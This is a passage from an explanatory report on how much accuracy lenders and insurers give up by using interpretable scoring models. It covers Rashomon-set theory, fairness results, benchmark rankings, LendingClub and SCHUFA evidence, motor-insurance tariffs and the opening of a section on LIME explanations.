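| H only | 5% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| U and H | 25% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Refused out of 400 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 |

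With the least-squares model, the lender wrongly refuses 200 people whose risk is only 5%. The logistic model is also wrong about everyone, by 2.7 percentage points, but it changes no decision, because nobody crosses the cutoff. Lost precision harms a lender's decisions only near the point where it decides. (Prices are less forgiving. A lender that set interest rates from the logistic estimates would overcharge everyone with a single flag.)

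The usual measures of accuracy differ little between the models. The AUC is 0.71 for every model in the table, because it depends only on how a model ranks applicants, and both additive models still rank those with both flags as the riskiest. The least-squares model raises the average squared error by only 3%, from 0.0825 to 0.085, although it triples the number of refusals. The lender could correct that model's decisions without changing the model, by moving the cutoff to 15%.

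The lender could also add one interaction term, an effect that applies only when both flags are present. The model's estimate is then 5%, plus 20 points for both flags together, which is exactly right and easier to explain than either additive version. The lender lost accuracy by insisting on separate effects, which the duty to explain does not require.

With very little data, the additive model would be the better choice even though it is wrong. If the lender had records of 32 past borrowers, eight in each group, the least-squares additive model would on average come slightly closer to the true risks than four separately estimated default rates, because eight people are too few to estimate a rate reliably. With 36 borrowers, the separate rates would be closer on average. Real lenders have far more borrowers but also far more inputs. Sixty yes-or-no inputs form 1,770 pairs, and even a large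 lender may have seen only a few dozen people with some of the rarer combinations.

### Other ways a duty can change the model

Limiting the number of inputs differs from limiting the model's form because it removes information that no interaction term can restore. If the example lender drops credit history, its only possible predictions are 15% for people with high balances and 5% for everyone else. It then refuses 200 people, half of them wrongly, and the AUC falls to 0.64. Rudin and colleagues, who deny that interpretability in general reduces accuracy, accept that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", especially in extremely small models.

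The pressure to cut inputs comes from the wish for a model that a person can understand as a whole. The law does not require models with so few inputs. A US lender that names four principal reasons for a decision may have used a hundred inputs to find them.

A lender may also force an input's effect to run in one direction, so that, for example, more missed payments never improve a score. Rudin and colleagues count this among the constraints that can make a model interpretable. Without it, a lender might give "too many missed payments" as a reason to an applicant who would have scored worse with one fewer. If the true effect runs in one direction, the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy on the whole population, and it helps with a small sample, where chance may make people with three missed payments look safer than people with two. It reduces accuracy if the true effect changes direction,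 as it would for an insurer whose drivers have fewer accidents up to the age of 60 and more after that.

Sometimes a constraint lowers a model's measured accuracy without making the model worse in practice. The pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of low risk. A rule that asthma can never lower the predicted risk would have made the model fit the hospital's records less well, but it would also have made the model safer to use.

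Disclosure can reduce the accuracy of any model because applicants can change their behavior in response. Suppose the example lender publishes its rule, and 40 of the 100 applicants with both flags move their card balances to accounts the credit bureau does not track. Their risk is still 25%, but their files now show only a short history. The group with only a short history grows from 100 people to 140, and its defaulters from 5 to 15, which raises its default rate from 5% to 10.7%. The next time the lender fits its model, it will refuse everyone with a short history, including the 100 people originally in this group, whose risk is still 5%.

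The risk of manipulation gives companies a defensible argument for secrecy, but the argument has limits. An applicant who really pays off a card may become a safer borrower, in which case disclosure helps both sides. An opaque model also doesn't prevent manipulation once the lender sends out faithful explanations that people can act on. A lender that fears manipulation can choose inputs that are hard to fake, but it will lose some accuracy if the inputs it drops were informative.

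### Why there may be little to lose

A well-known source of the belief that accuracy requires complexity is the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). He wrote in 2001 that simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors, and he called this conflict the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers that this is generally untrue when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can end up differently, as plainly happens with loans. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in tasks without this noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the same image always contains a chair.

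According to Rudin, Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because the simple models of his time were too crude. In a linear model, risk has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate, which Rudin considers inappropriate for any model in criminal justice or health care. Breiman's method for growing decision trees chose splits by rules of thumb because the computers of 1984 could not search for the best tree overall. Software can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including these optimised trees and generalised additive models, in which each input can have a curved effect.

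One of Rudin's main sources is Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scoring models at Fair Isaac. In a reply to Breiman's paper, Hoadley reported that all the models he had fitted with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. Adjusting for interactions did not improve on a large scorecard he called the Fat Scorecard, which slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights built on the same data. Breiman dismissed this result as an exception, but Rudin considers it typical. The result is old, covers one dataset and comes from a company that sells scorecards. It also concerns the model's form, not its size, since even 27 characteristics are nearly twice as many as the longest typical scorecard has.

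The theory behind Rudin's position starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as every model in a given class whose error on a dataset exceeds the lowest achievable error by no more than a chosen tolerance. If the best model has a 20% error rate and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error rate of at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the class.

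A large Rashomon set is more likely to include a readable model. Semenova and colleagues imagine a class of 100,000 complex models, 1% of which are nearly as good as the best. If the simple models were 526 of these picked at random, at least one would almost certainly be in that 1%. The researchers point out that nobody chooses readable models at random, so they also prove a more realistic result, that a large Rashomon set contains a simple model if every complex model has a simple one close to it and small changes to a model cause only small changes in its error.

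A lender cannot confirm in advance that this will work on new applicants, because the guarantee depends on the models' true error across the whole population, which nobody can observe. But if several quite different methods reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, that is an indirect sign that the Rashomon set may well be large, and searching it for a readable model is worth the effort. The search can take much more computation than running the standard methods, so Semenova and colleagues suggest running those first.

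Why should noise make the set larger? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace a chain of four steps:

1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. A model that looks good on the training data is then more likely to disappoint on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on data they have held back, and switch to a simpler class.
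4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best.

Semenova and colleagues tested parts of the chain by flipping up to a quarter of the recorded outcomes in 12 datasets, including FICO credit data. As they added noise, the number of small decision trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. In other experiments, noise led the standard validation procedure to choose shallower trees and boosted models with fewer trees. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theory.

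The argument is weaker for large lenders. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), an analyst with noisy outcomes has to simplify even if a complex process produced the data, or the model will fit the noise. But that need fades as data accumulate. In the 2023 paper's formula for how much worse a model may perform on new data, the main term depends on the variance of the error divided by the number of records, so ten times as many borrowers make up for ten times the variance. The example lender's outcomes are very noisy, with three-quarters of its riskiest applicants repaying, but 36 records were enough to justify the interaction. A bank with millions of accounts can use a fairly complex model if the underlying pattern is complex.

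Models with nearly the same average error can also make very different decisions. The least-squares additive model has an average squared error only 0.0025 above the minimum, so it belongs to the Rashomon set at any tolerance larger than that. Yet it refuses three times as many people as the correct model. A lender that finds a readable model in the set still has to check which applicants it treats differently.

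### The case against simple rules

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues that simplifying a decision rule harms disadvantaged people as well as making the rule less accurate. For instance, if a college stops reading admissions essays, a student from a poor school who writes brilliantly loses a way to show it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's mathematical model has an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. People with the same record are equally good applicants regardless of group, but good records are rarer in the disadvantaged group. A simple rule sorts people into cells using only some of their features and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Dropping inputs or using a short decision tree produces such a rule. They prove that every simple rule has a better alternative. At any admission rate, the alternative does at least as well on both the quality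 of the people admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group, and at some rate it does strictly better on both.

They also prove that simplifying a model gives decision-makers a reason to consider group membership. Suppose the example lender drops credit history, and that among its applicants with high balances, three-quarters of recent immigrants have a short history, compared with a quarter of everyone else. The average risk in this group is then 20% for immigrants and 10% for the others. Without credit history, the lender could predict better by asking who is an immigrant, and would treat immigrants worse as a result. If its model used both balance and credit history, knowing who is an immigrant would not improve its predictions.

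I think this second result is more worrying for lenders, because the improvement the first guarantees can be tiny. Kleinberg and Mullainathan work through a case in which the best applicants are those with two qualifications. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the advantaged half of applicants have the first qualification and 80% have the second, compared with 10% and 20% of the disadvantaged half, and that the two are independent within each group. If an employer has jobs for 37% of applicants and looks only at the first qualification, 10% of its hires come from the disadvantaged group, and 74% of all its hires have both qualifications.

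The superior rule first hires everyone from the disadvantaged group who has both qualifications, then fills the remaining jobs as before. The figures rise to 10.6% and 74.2%. Hiring only people with both would raise the second figure to 100%, but the disadvantaged group's share would fall to 2.7%. So the theorem does not mean that the most accurate rule is the fairest. The superior rule here also favours one of two equally qualified people because of their group. A US lender may not do this on the basis of race or sex.

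### A regulator who sees only a summary

The economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess ask whether a regulator should require readable models. In their analysis, a lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also cares about something else, such as equal treatment of minorities or losses in a recession. The regulator cannot understand a complex model, but it can see a short description of one, made by fitting a linear regression to the model's predictions using a few inputs. The regulator sets the coefficients this regression must have, and the lender may choose everything the description leaves out.

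Their central result is that this arrangement serves the regulator better than a rule allowing only simple models if the regulator's disagreement with the lender is easier to capture in a short description than default risk is. The description should therefore use the inputs that best reveal the disagreement, even if other inputs would summarise the model better. If the regulator is concerned about racial disparity, these are the inputs that best predict who belongs to a minority.

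Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested this on the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on four-fifths of the files, using 518 variables to predict default within two years, and measured the results on the rest. The lender approved anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%. The lender's simple alternative was a linear regression on five inputs.

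| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unregulated | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general description | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, description aimed at disparities | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Five inputs, lender's preferred version | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Five inputs, regulator's preferred version | 1.0 point | 0.1142 |

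The description aimed at disparities nearly closed the gap, and the boosted trees still predicted better than either simple model. The general description left almost as large a gap as the regulator's simple model, so its advantage was mostly in accuracy. In a second test, on recession losses, the choice of description made little difference because the inputs that predicted default also revealed most of the disagreement.

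The comparison puts simple models at a disadvantage because the regression used only five inputs. It predicted worse than a standard commercial credit score alone, which had an error of 0.1031. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959. Discarding inputs therefore accounted for about 85% of the accuracy the lender lost by moving from boosted trees to the five-input regression, and giving up curves and interactions for only about 15%. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess report that their conclusions hold with more than five inputs, but they did not test the curved additive models or optimised trees that Rudin recommends.

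Their description is also meant for a supervisor. It covers the model's average behavior and would not give a refused applicant the principal reasons. For the example lender, a description based on card balances alone would give an average risk of 15% with the flag and 5% without it, and the lender could change how it treated credit history in any way that left those two averages unchanged.

The loss of accuracy can also depend on the stage at which a rule applies. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes rules that apply before a company trains its model, after training but before use, and after use. It also notes that a regulator can check compliance at a different stage from the one the rule governs. A requirement to use scorecards restricts the lender before anyone knows how much accuracy will be lost. A limit on the trained model's behaviour lets the lender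 look for the most accurate model that meets it, but somebody has to be able to test the model.

### Where the arguments really conflict

Much of the dispute is over what "simple" means. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that every applicant's true quality is known. This removes estimation error, the only kind of error that simplicity can reduce. Their proof covers rules that group people together by ignoring information, so an additive model that uses every input is not simple in their sense. They say that other definitions of simplicity might lead to different results. Rudin accepts that some noisy problems need more than a linear model, and she and her colleagues acknowledge in a survey that very small models lose accuracy. Both sides can accept that the example lender should keep both flags and add the interaction.

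Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a lender loses by using a carefully built readable model. Rudin expects almost no loss in noisy problems, while the case for complex models depends on the loss being large enough to matter. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's own data give Rudin some support, since a logistic regression on all 518 variables had an AUC of 0.863, against 0.868 for the best boosted trees. Few people would call a formula with 518 terms readable, but it splits each applicant's score exactly into contributions from each term, which is most of what a lender needs to identify the principal reasons for a decision. Whether a gap of 0.005 matters depends on the lender's volume and on how many applicants are close to its cutoff.

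The other disagreement is about trust. Rudin and colleagues object to explaining an opaque model when a readable one would do, because the explanation may be misleading and may give the model undeserved authority. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess accept an incomplete description, provided it covers what the regulator cares about and the lender cannot falsify it. Their regulator fits the regression to the model's real predictions. If the regulator had to rely on coefficients reported by the lender, it could not rule out falsification, and the gain from allowing complex models could disappear.

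## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up in credit and insurance pricing?

The loss in accuracy depends mainly on which interpretable model a company picks. In the credit studies below, logistic regression, still the standard method in banking, had an AUC 0.003 to nearly 0.06 lower than opaque models. Additive models with curved effects do better, and on one large set of personal loans they ranked borrowers slightly more accurately than boosted trees.

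The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the best known of these additive models. Like boosted trees, it adds up many small decision trees that each correct the total so far, but each tree may use only one input. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) describe in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* how training takes the inputs in turn, one small tree at a time, for up to ten thousand rounds. The trees for each input, such as card balances, then combine into a single curve that the lender can plot and check. The lender can also allow terms for a few pairs of inputs, so an EBM could represent the example lender's rule exactly.

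### Rankings over many datasets

Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty datasets. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call the result strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but note that the study covers few interpretable methods other than additive ones.

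Billa and colleagues tuned 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 where the task was to predict an amount, the EBM did best, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) and other methods that can represent curves. Linear models did badly. The other 79 datasets posed yes-or-no problems, the kind a lender faces. The EBM had a slight lead on these, but most of the other methods were hard to tell apart statistically, and the researchers could not predict from a dataset's size, noise or balance which method would win. The study included no opaque models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy interpretable models give up. It does suggest that a lender choosing among interpretable models can often pick the clearest one, whereas an insurer predicting claim costs should take more care over the model's form.

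TabArena, a public ranking of prediction methods for tables, includes both kinds of model. To set it up, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Methods earn Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full ranking of 99 entries as it stood in October 2026. These are some of the results for its 38 classification datasets, with the Elo gaps turned into win rates:

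| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (tabular foundation model) | 1,929 | 97% | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 66% | 19% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 64% | 19% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,365 | 59% | 20% |
| EBM | 1,302 | – | 22% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 1,070 | 21% | 32% |

The win rates make the EBM look worse than it is, because a method that is slightly better on every dataset wins every time. The last column gives a sense of size. It shows the average share of a method's error that the best method on each dataset would have eliminated, and it implies that the EBM makes roughly 3 to 4% more error than LightGBM. For two-class problems TabArena counts error as the distance from a perfect AUC. If LightGBM reached 0.750 on some lending problem, a typical gap would therefore put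 the EBM at about 0.741 and logistic regression at about 0.70. (This is a rough conversion, since the averages also include problems with more than two classes.)

The foundation models' lead is much larger, but it may not carry over to credit. Much of the error in predicting defaults comes from chance, and no model can remove it. Cheng and colleagues warn that their training filters out tables with weak signals, so their model may perform worse on noisy real data, such as loan records.

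The EBM's figure also comes from an average of several models, because TabArena by default combines those from eight rounds of training on different parts of the data. The tuned entries in the table average in further versions. An average of several EBMs is still a sum of one curve per input if the lender averages their log-odds, but averaging their probabilities loses this exact breakdown.

Lenders train models on past borrowers and predict for future ones, whereas TabArena accepts only datasets that suit a random split. A sister benchmark, BeyondArena, adds datasets split by time or by group. The Elo ratings that Cheng and colleagues report for its 98 classification datasets imply that LightGBM would beat logistic regression 75% of the time, compared with 88% on TabArena. The two collections differ in other ways too, but it is plausible that splitting by time or group shrinks LightGBM's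 advantage, because a flexible model can learn patterns that later disappear.

### Readable versions of foundation models

If foundation models turn out to predict defaults much better, lenders will give up more accuracy by using interpretable models. In 2026, several research groups tried to get the accuracy of foundation models in a form people can read.

The most conservative approach uses the foundation model only to help design an additive model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a foundation model to choose which of the many possible pairs of inputs the additive model should include. The finished model is still a sum of curves and pair effects, so the lender can explain it without mentioning the foundation model.

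*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model whose predictions depend explicitly on weighted training examples. A lender using it could show a refused applicant which past borrowers had the most weight in the estimate. That might help the applicant contest the decision, but it does not supply the principal reasons US law requires, because it does not show which facts made those borrowers similar to the applicant.

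Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, go further and produce a separate linear formula for each applicant. Their method, TICL³, works in four steps:

1. It fits one linear rule to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset.
2. For a new applicant, it finds the 400 past cases that the foundation model represents as most similar.
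3. It fits a second linear rule to the errors the first one makes on those cases.
4. It adds the two rules together and uses the sum to make the prediction.

TICL³ classified an average of 83.4% of cases correctly across 386 comparisons, compared with 84.5% for the foundation model it learned from, 82.1% for CatBoost, 81.0% for the EBM and 76.0% for logistic regression. However, Eisenberg and colleagues gave every method at most 1,600 training rows. Banks usually have far more, and foundation models perform best on small tables.

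The reasons are exact only for the final sum. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not show how an input affected the choice of similar cases or the coefficients, so an input with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced the result. Small changes in an application can also change which similar cases are used and substantially alter the explanation. A faster variant returned only zeros, and therefore no reasons, for 44% of real cases.

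The example lender shows how this could mislead. Suppose the first rule is the least-squares additive model, which predicts 20% for an applicant with both high card balances and a short history, and the 400 neighbours all have both flags. Because the flags never vary among them, the second rule cannot attribute any risk to either one, and it adds the missing 5 points to the baseline. Ignoring the penalty that shrinks the coefficients, the method would report a baseline of 15%, plus 5 points for card balances and 5 for short history. These add up to 25%, but no applicant of this lender has a risk of 15%, and the refused applicant would not learn that either flag alone is harmless.

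### What lenders' own data show

General rankings average results across medicine, marketing and other fields, so evidence from loans is more relevant here. The table shows AUCs from two recent studies and from the US card files that Blattner, Nelson and Spiess used.

| Borrowers | Logistic regression | EBM | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub personal loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 (boosted trees) |
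| US credit card holders | 0.863 | – | 0.868 (boosted trees) |
| Southern European digital lender | 0.734 | – | 0.792 (neural network) |

The LendingClub figures come from Schwartz and colleagues. LendingClub was a US platform where people lent to each other until 2020, and about 20% of the loans in the study defaulted. The researchers trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on loans from August 2015 to December 2018, much as a real lender would have to. They then ranked the 87 inputs by importance and rebuilt the EBM with fewer of them. Accuracy hardly improved beyond ten inputs. Adding up to nine interactions raised their measures of accuracy by at most 0.4%. One interaction implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans.

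The study is good evidence that an additive model can match boosted trees on consumer loans, but weaker evidence that ten facts about an applicant are enough. One of the ten is the applicant's FICO score, which itself summarises a credit file, and a US lender would need the factors behind that score to explain a refusal. Schwartz and colleagues also say they did not tune their starting models extensively, and better tuning might have helped the boosted trees more than the additive model.

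*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports the largest recent gap, based on 20,000 applications to a digital lender, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. The neural network beat logistic regression by 0.058, more than ten times the difference between the models on the US card files. An additive model with curves might have closed part of that gap.

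The neural network also treated a disadvantaged group worse. This group's rate of favourable decisions was 67% of the rate for other applicants under logistic regression and 58% under the neural network. Alcarva then retrained the models to reduce the disparity. One retrained version raised the ratio to 84%, but its AUC of 0.765 kept only about half of the accuracy gain over the original logistic regression. A lender that has to meet a fairness standard may therefore lose less accuracy by choosing an interpretable model than a comparison of the original models would suggest.

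Older research found gaps that fall between these extremes. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* reports that a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on several credit datasets and found that models combining many smaller ones gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. That benchmark predates much of the work on additive models.

### From AUC to loans and losses

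We can translate a 0.058 gap in AUC into lending decisions by taking 10,000 applicants of whom 1,520 will default, as at Alcarva's lender, and assuming that the scores of repayers and defaulters each follow a bell curve of the same width. The AUC then determines how far apart the two curves are, which lets us calculate how many repayers and defaulters get a loan at any cutoff.

| | Logistic regression | Neural network |
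|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Defaults if the lender makes 7,000 loans | 635 | 509 |
| Loans it can make with 9.1% defaulting | 7,000 | about 8,070 |

If each default costs €4,000, the neural network saves about €500,000, or €72 per loan. The lender could instead keep its default rate the same and approve about 1,070 more people. Either gain justifies considerable effort to explain the network's decisions.

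By the same calculation, the LendingClub differences look very small. If 2,000 of 10,000 applicants would default, a lender making 7,000 loans would approve about 1,043 defaulters with logistic regression, 1,035 with boosted trees and 1,021 with the EBM. A badly set cutoff could easily make a bigger difference than the choice of model.

AUC is an imperfect guide to how much a lender will earn, because it averages over every possible cutoff and the lender uses only one. It also ignores whether the predicted risks are right on average, which matters if they determine the interest rate. For example, researchers used records from a large trade credit insurer, which covers companies against customers who don't pay. They trained models on about 76,000 one-year exposures to European companies in 2019, then simulated lending €100 in later years to every company with a good enough predicted grade.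 Boosted trees had the highest AUC, with the EBM close behind, but a neural network with one of the lowest AUCs earned the most.

In that simulation, the best additive model earned 14 to 21 cents less per €100 a year than the neural network, and the older readable methods earned about 25 to 30 cents less. The additive models earned no less than boosted trees. Forcing some of the EBM's curves to only rise or only fall, so that higher retained earnings never raised a company's estimated risk, also cost nothing. However, the simulation assumed that every borrower would accept the interest rate implied by the model's estimate, up to a cap. A model that overestimated risk could therefore earn more than it would in a market where borrowers can go elsewhere.

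For large banks, accuracy also affects how much capital they must hold. In work cited by Schwartz and colleagues, Alonso and Carbó, two economists at the Bank of Spain, estimated that machine learning could reduce this requirement by 12.4% to 17%. This is probably the strongest financial argument for opaque models, but the estimate compares them with traditional methods. The advantage would be smaller for a bank that could switch to an EBM instead.

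### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

In March 2026 SCHUFA, the German credit bureau whose earlier scores have been the subject of court cases, introduced a score that uses 12 criteria in place of about 250 data points. A person earns points for each criterion, which add up to a score between 100 and 999. The criteria include the age of the person's oldest bank contract, how long they have lived at their current address, recent credit enquiries and recorded payment problems. This is a traditional scorecard with a typical number of criteria.

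SCHUFA is well placed to measure how much accuracy the simpler score gives up, since it holds data on most adults in Germany and can see who later defaulted. But it does not appear to have published the AUC of the old and new scores for the same people, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new score predicts worse. Schwartz and colleagues lost almost no accuracy by going from 87 inputs to ten, but Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's five-input model did much worse than one with 518. Twelve well-chosen criteria are probably enough to keep most of the accuracy, especially if many of the 250 data points measured the same few things in different ways.

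Even a good comparison of the two scores would not show what lenders lose. A bank usually combines a bureau's score with its own information, such as income and current account transactions, which may make up for whatever the shorter score leaves out. Banks also have to test a new score on their past loans and reset their cutoffs before relying on it, so adoption takes time.

The gain for consumers is easier to see, because they can find out which criterion lowered their score. They may also object to some of the criteria. For example, when someone moves to another city for a better job, the count of time at their current address restarts, even though the move may have made them a safer borrower. The old score may have contained the same rule, but nobody outside SCHUFA could have identified it.

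### Motor insurance

Car insurers have long set prices with generalised linear models (GLMs), which work much like scorecards except that the effects multiply. An insurer might start from a base premium of €200, double it for young drivers and double it again for powerful cars. Customers can check such a price with a calculator. Insurers often fit one model to predict how many claims a driver will make and another to predict how much each claim will cost.

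Boosted trees can find combinations of risk factors that a simple GLM misses. Noll, Salzmann and Wüthrich used a public file of 678,013 French motor policies to predict the number of claims per driver, and measured errors with the Poisson deviance, a standard measure for counts. On policies held back for testing, a GLM reduced the error by roughly 5% compared with giving everyone the average rate, and boosted trees reduced it by roughly 7%. Both reductions are small because accidents are mostly a matter of chance, but the GLM's was more than a quarter smaller than that of the boosted trees.

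Competition can make such differences expensive. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of four kinds of driver, and its GLM has one factor for age and one for engine power but none for their combination.

| Driver | True average cost | GLM premium |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | €200 | €180 |
| Young only | €400 | €420 |
| Powerful car only | €400 | €420 |
| Both | €1,000 | €980 |

Ignoring expenses, the insurer breaks even as long as it keeps all four groups. But if a competitor with a better model offers the two middle groups a €400 premium, they will leave. The insurer then collects €1,160 from each remaining pair of drivers and pays out €1,200. A lender with a slightly worse model makes a few more bad loans, but an insurer can lose the customers whose overpayments were covering its mistakes.

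An interpretable model can fix this with one more factor. If the insurer keeps the base of €200 and the two factors of 2, and multiplies by a further 1.25 when a young driver has a powerful car, all four prices are exactly right. Finding the combinations that matter among dozens of variables is harder, but an opaque model can help. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté developed a procedure that trains boosted trees, uses them to decide how to group ages, regions and other values and which interactions to include, and then fits a GLM with those groups and interactions. On six public sets of claims data, the GLM came close to the boosted trees and outperformed simpler substitutes.

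Such a distilled tariff is interpretable if the insurer uses the GLM to set the premium, because the GLM's factors are then the exact reason for the price, however the insurer found them. If the boosted trees still set the premium and the insurer shows customers the GLM, the GLM is a post-hoc explanation, and it will be wrong wherever the two models give different prices.

Regulation in the United States favours the first arrangement. Most states require car insurers to file their rates with a regulator, and the rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In some states, the regulator must approve the rates before insurers can use them. An insurer can file boosted trees in principle, since a computer can reproduce every premium, but the regulator will also want to know why each variable belongs in the price and whether its effect makes sense. The insurer can explain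 this far more easily with a table of factors than with several hundred trees.

California also has a rule that is hard to apply to opaque models. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires car insurers to give the most weight to a driver's safety record, then annual mileage, then years of driving experience. An insurer can calculate each variable's weight from the factors in a GLM, but in boosted trees the weight depends on how it is measured, so the insurer would first have to agree on a method with the regulator. EU law generally prevents governments from requiring advance approval of premiums, which leaves European insurers freer to price with opaque models.

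### Why the studies disagree

Some of the variation between studies reflects real differences in the data. Credit data often include variables that already capture some of the nonlinear effects and interactions that boosted trees would otherwise detect. A debt-to-income ratio or a FICO score, for example, combines several facts into one number, so a model that simply adds up the effects of its inputs may be enough. LendingClub's records cover only people it had approved, so its screening had already removed many of the applicants any model could easily classify. This lowers every model's AUC and may also reduce the differences between models.

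Other variation comes from how the models are compared, and the most common fault is a weak baseline. Researchers who present a new method have much more reason to tune it carefully than to tune its rivals. Billa and colleagues give an example among interpretable models. The inventors of IGANN, a neural additive model, found that it could outperform the EBM, but they had set the number of interactions in the EBM to zero. With a wider search over settings, the EBM often outperformed IGANN.

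The choice of software and settings can reverse the result of a comparison with opaque models. In the TabArena classification table, the EBM with default settings has an Elo of 1,245, above default XGBoost (1,225) and default LightGBM (1,185) but below default CatBoost (1,377). A study could therefore report that the EBM beats boosted trees or that it loses to them, depending on which software the researchers used and whether they tuned it. Researchers also put logistic regression at a disadvantage when they feed it raw inputs, because a bank would first divide each input into ranges, as scorecards do, which lets the model fit curved relationships.

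Leaked information is harder to notice. LendingClub's public files include payments received and money recovered after default, which nobody knows when deciding on an application. Any model that uses these fields will look almost perfect, so the leak can hide a real gap between interpretable and flexible models. Insurance files may contain several nearly identical rows for the same policy, and a random split puts some in the training data and some in the test data. This kind of leak exaggerates the gap, because a flexible model can memorise the rows and a GLM with a few dozen factors cannot.

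Erickson and colleagues found faults in most of the datasets researchers use. Their TabArena checks, which also exclude duplicates, very small datasets and tasks nobody faces in practice, left only 9 of the 72 datasets in CC-18 and 39 of the 300 in TALENT, two popular collections. Eisenberg and colleagues drew 250 of their 386 comparisons from these two collections. On the TALENT datasets, the EBM was 2 percentage points less accurate than CatBoost, but on those that passed TabArena's checks, the gap was 0.1 points.

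Many credit datasets are also too small for researchers to measure the difference in accuracy precisely. Some widely used ones contain only about 1,000 loans. If researchers test a model on about 200 of those loans, and 60 of the borrowers defaulted, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.08. Comparing two models on the same borrowers reduces the uncertainty somewhat, because both tend to be wrong about the same people, but a single test of that size could still easily miss an AUC gap of 0.03 or produce one by chance.

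## How do SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods produce reasons?

A lender that uses boosted trees or a neural network for accuracy needs a separate method to find the reasons for each decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all change an applicant's file, run the model on the altered versions and compare the predictions. They differ in which versions they try and what they calculate from the results, and these differences can change which reason comes first.

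### LIME fits a simple formula around one applicant

A model may be too complex to summarise as a whole, but a simple formula may still describe how it treats files close to one applicant's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to find such a formula. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the file, each with some facts removed at random.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy.
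3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the opaque model's predictions, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

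Here $x$ is the applicant's file, $f$ is the opaque model and $g$ is a candidate from the class $G$ of simple models. Each $z$ is an altered copy of the file, and $z'$ records in ones and zeros which facts the copy keeps. $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $\pi_x$ falls as that distance grows. $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of inputs. $\xi(x)$ is the simple model with the lowest total.

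The example lender's refused applicant has both flags, U (high card balances) and H (short credit history), so there are only four possible copies. Suppose LIME samples all four equally often and cuts a copy's weight to a third for each flag removed. The best-fitting formula then starts at −6.25% and adds 15 percentage points for each flag. It gives 23.75% for the applicant, close to the model's 25%. It is further off for someone with one flag, giving 8.75% when the model predicts 5%. For someone with neither flag it gives −6.25%, which is impossible.

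The 15 points depend on $\sigma$, which the lender chooses. If all four copies count equally, each flag gets 10 points. As the weight concentrates on the applicant's own file, the figure rises towards 20.

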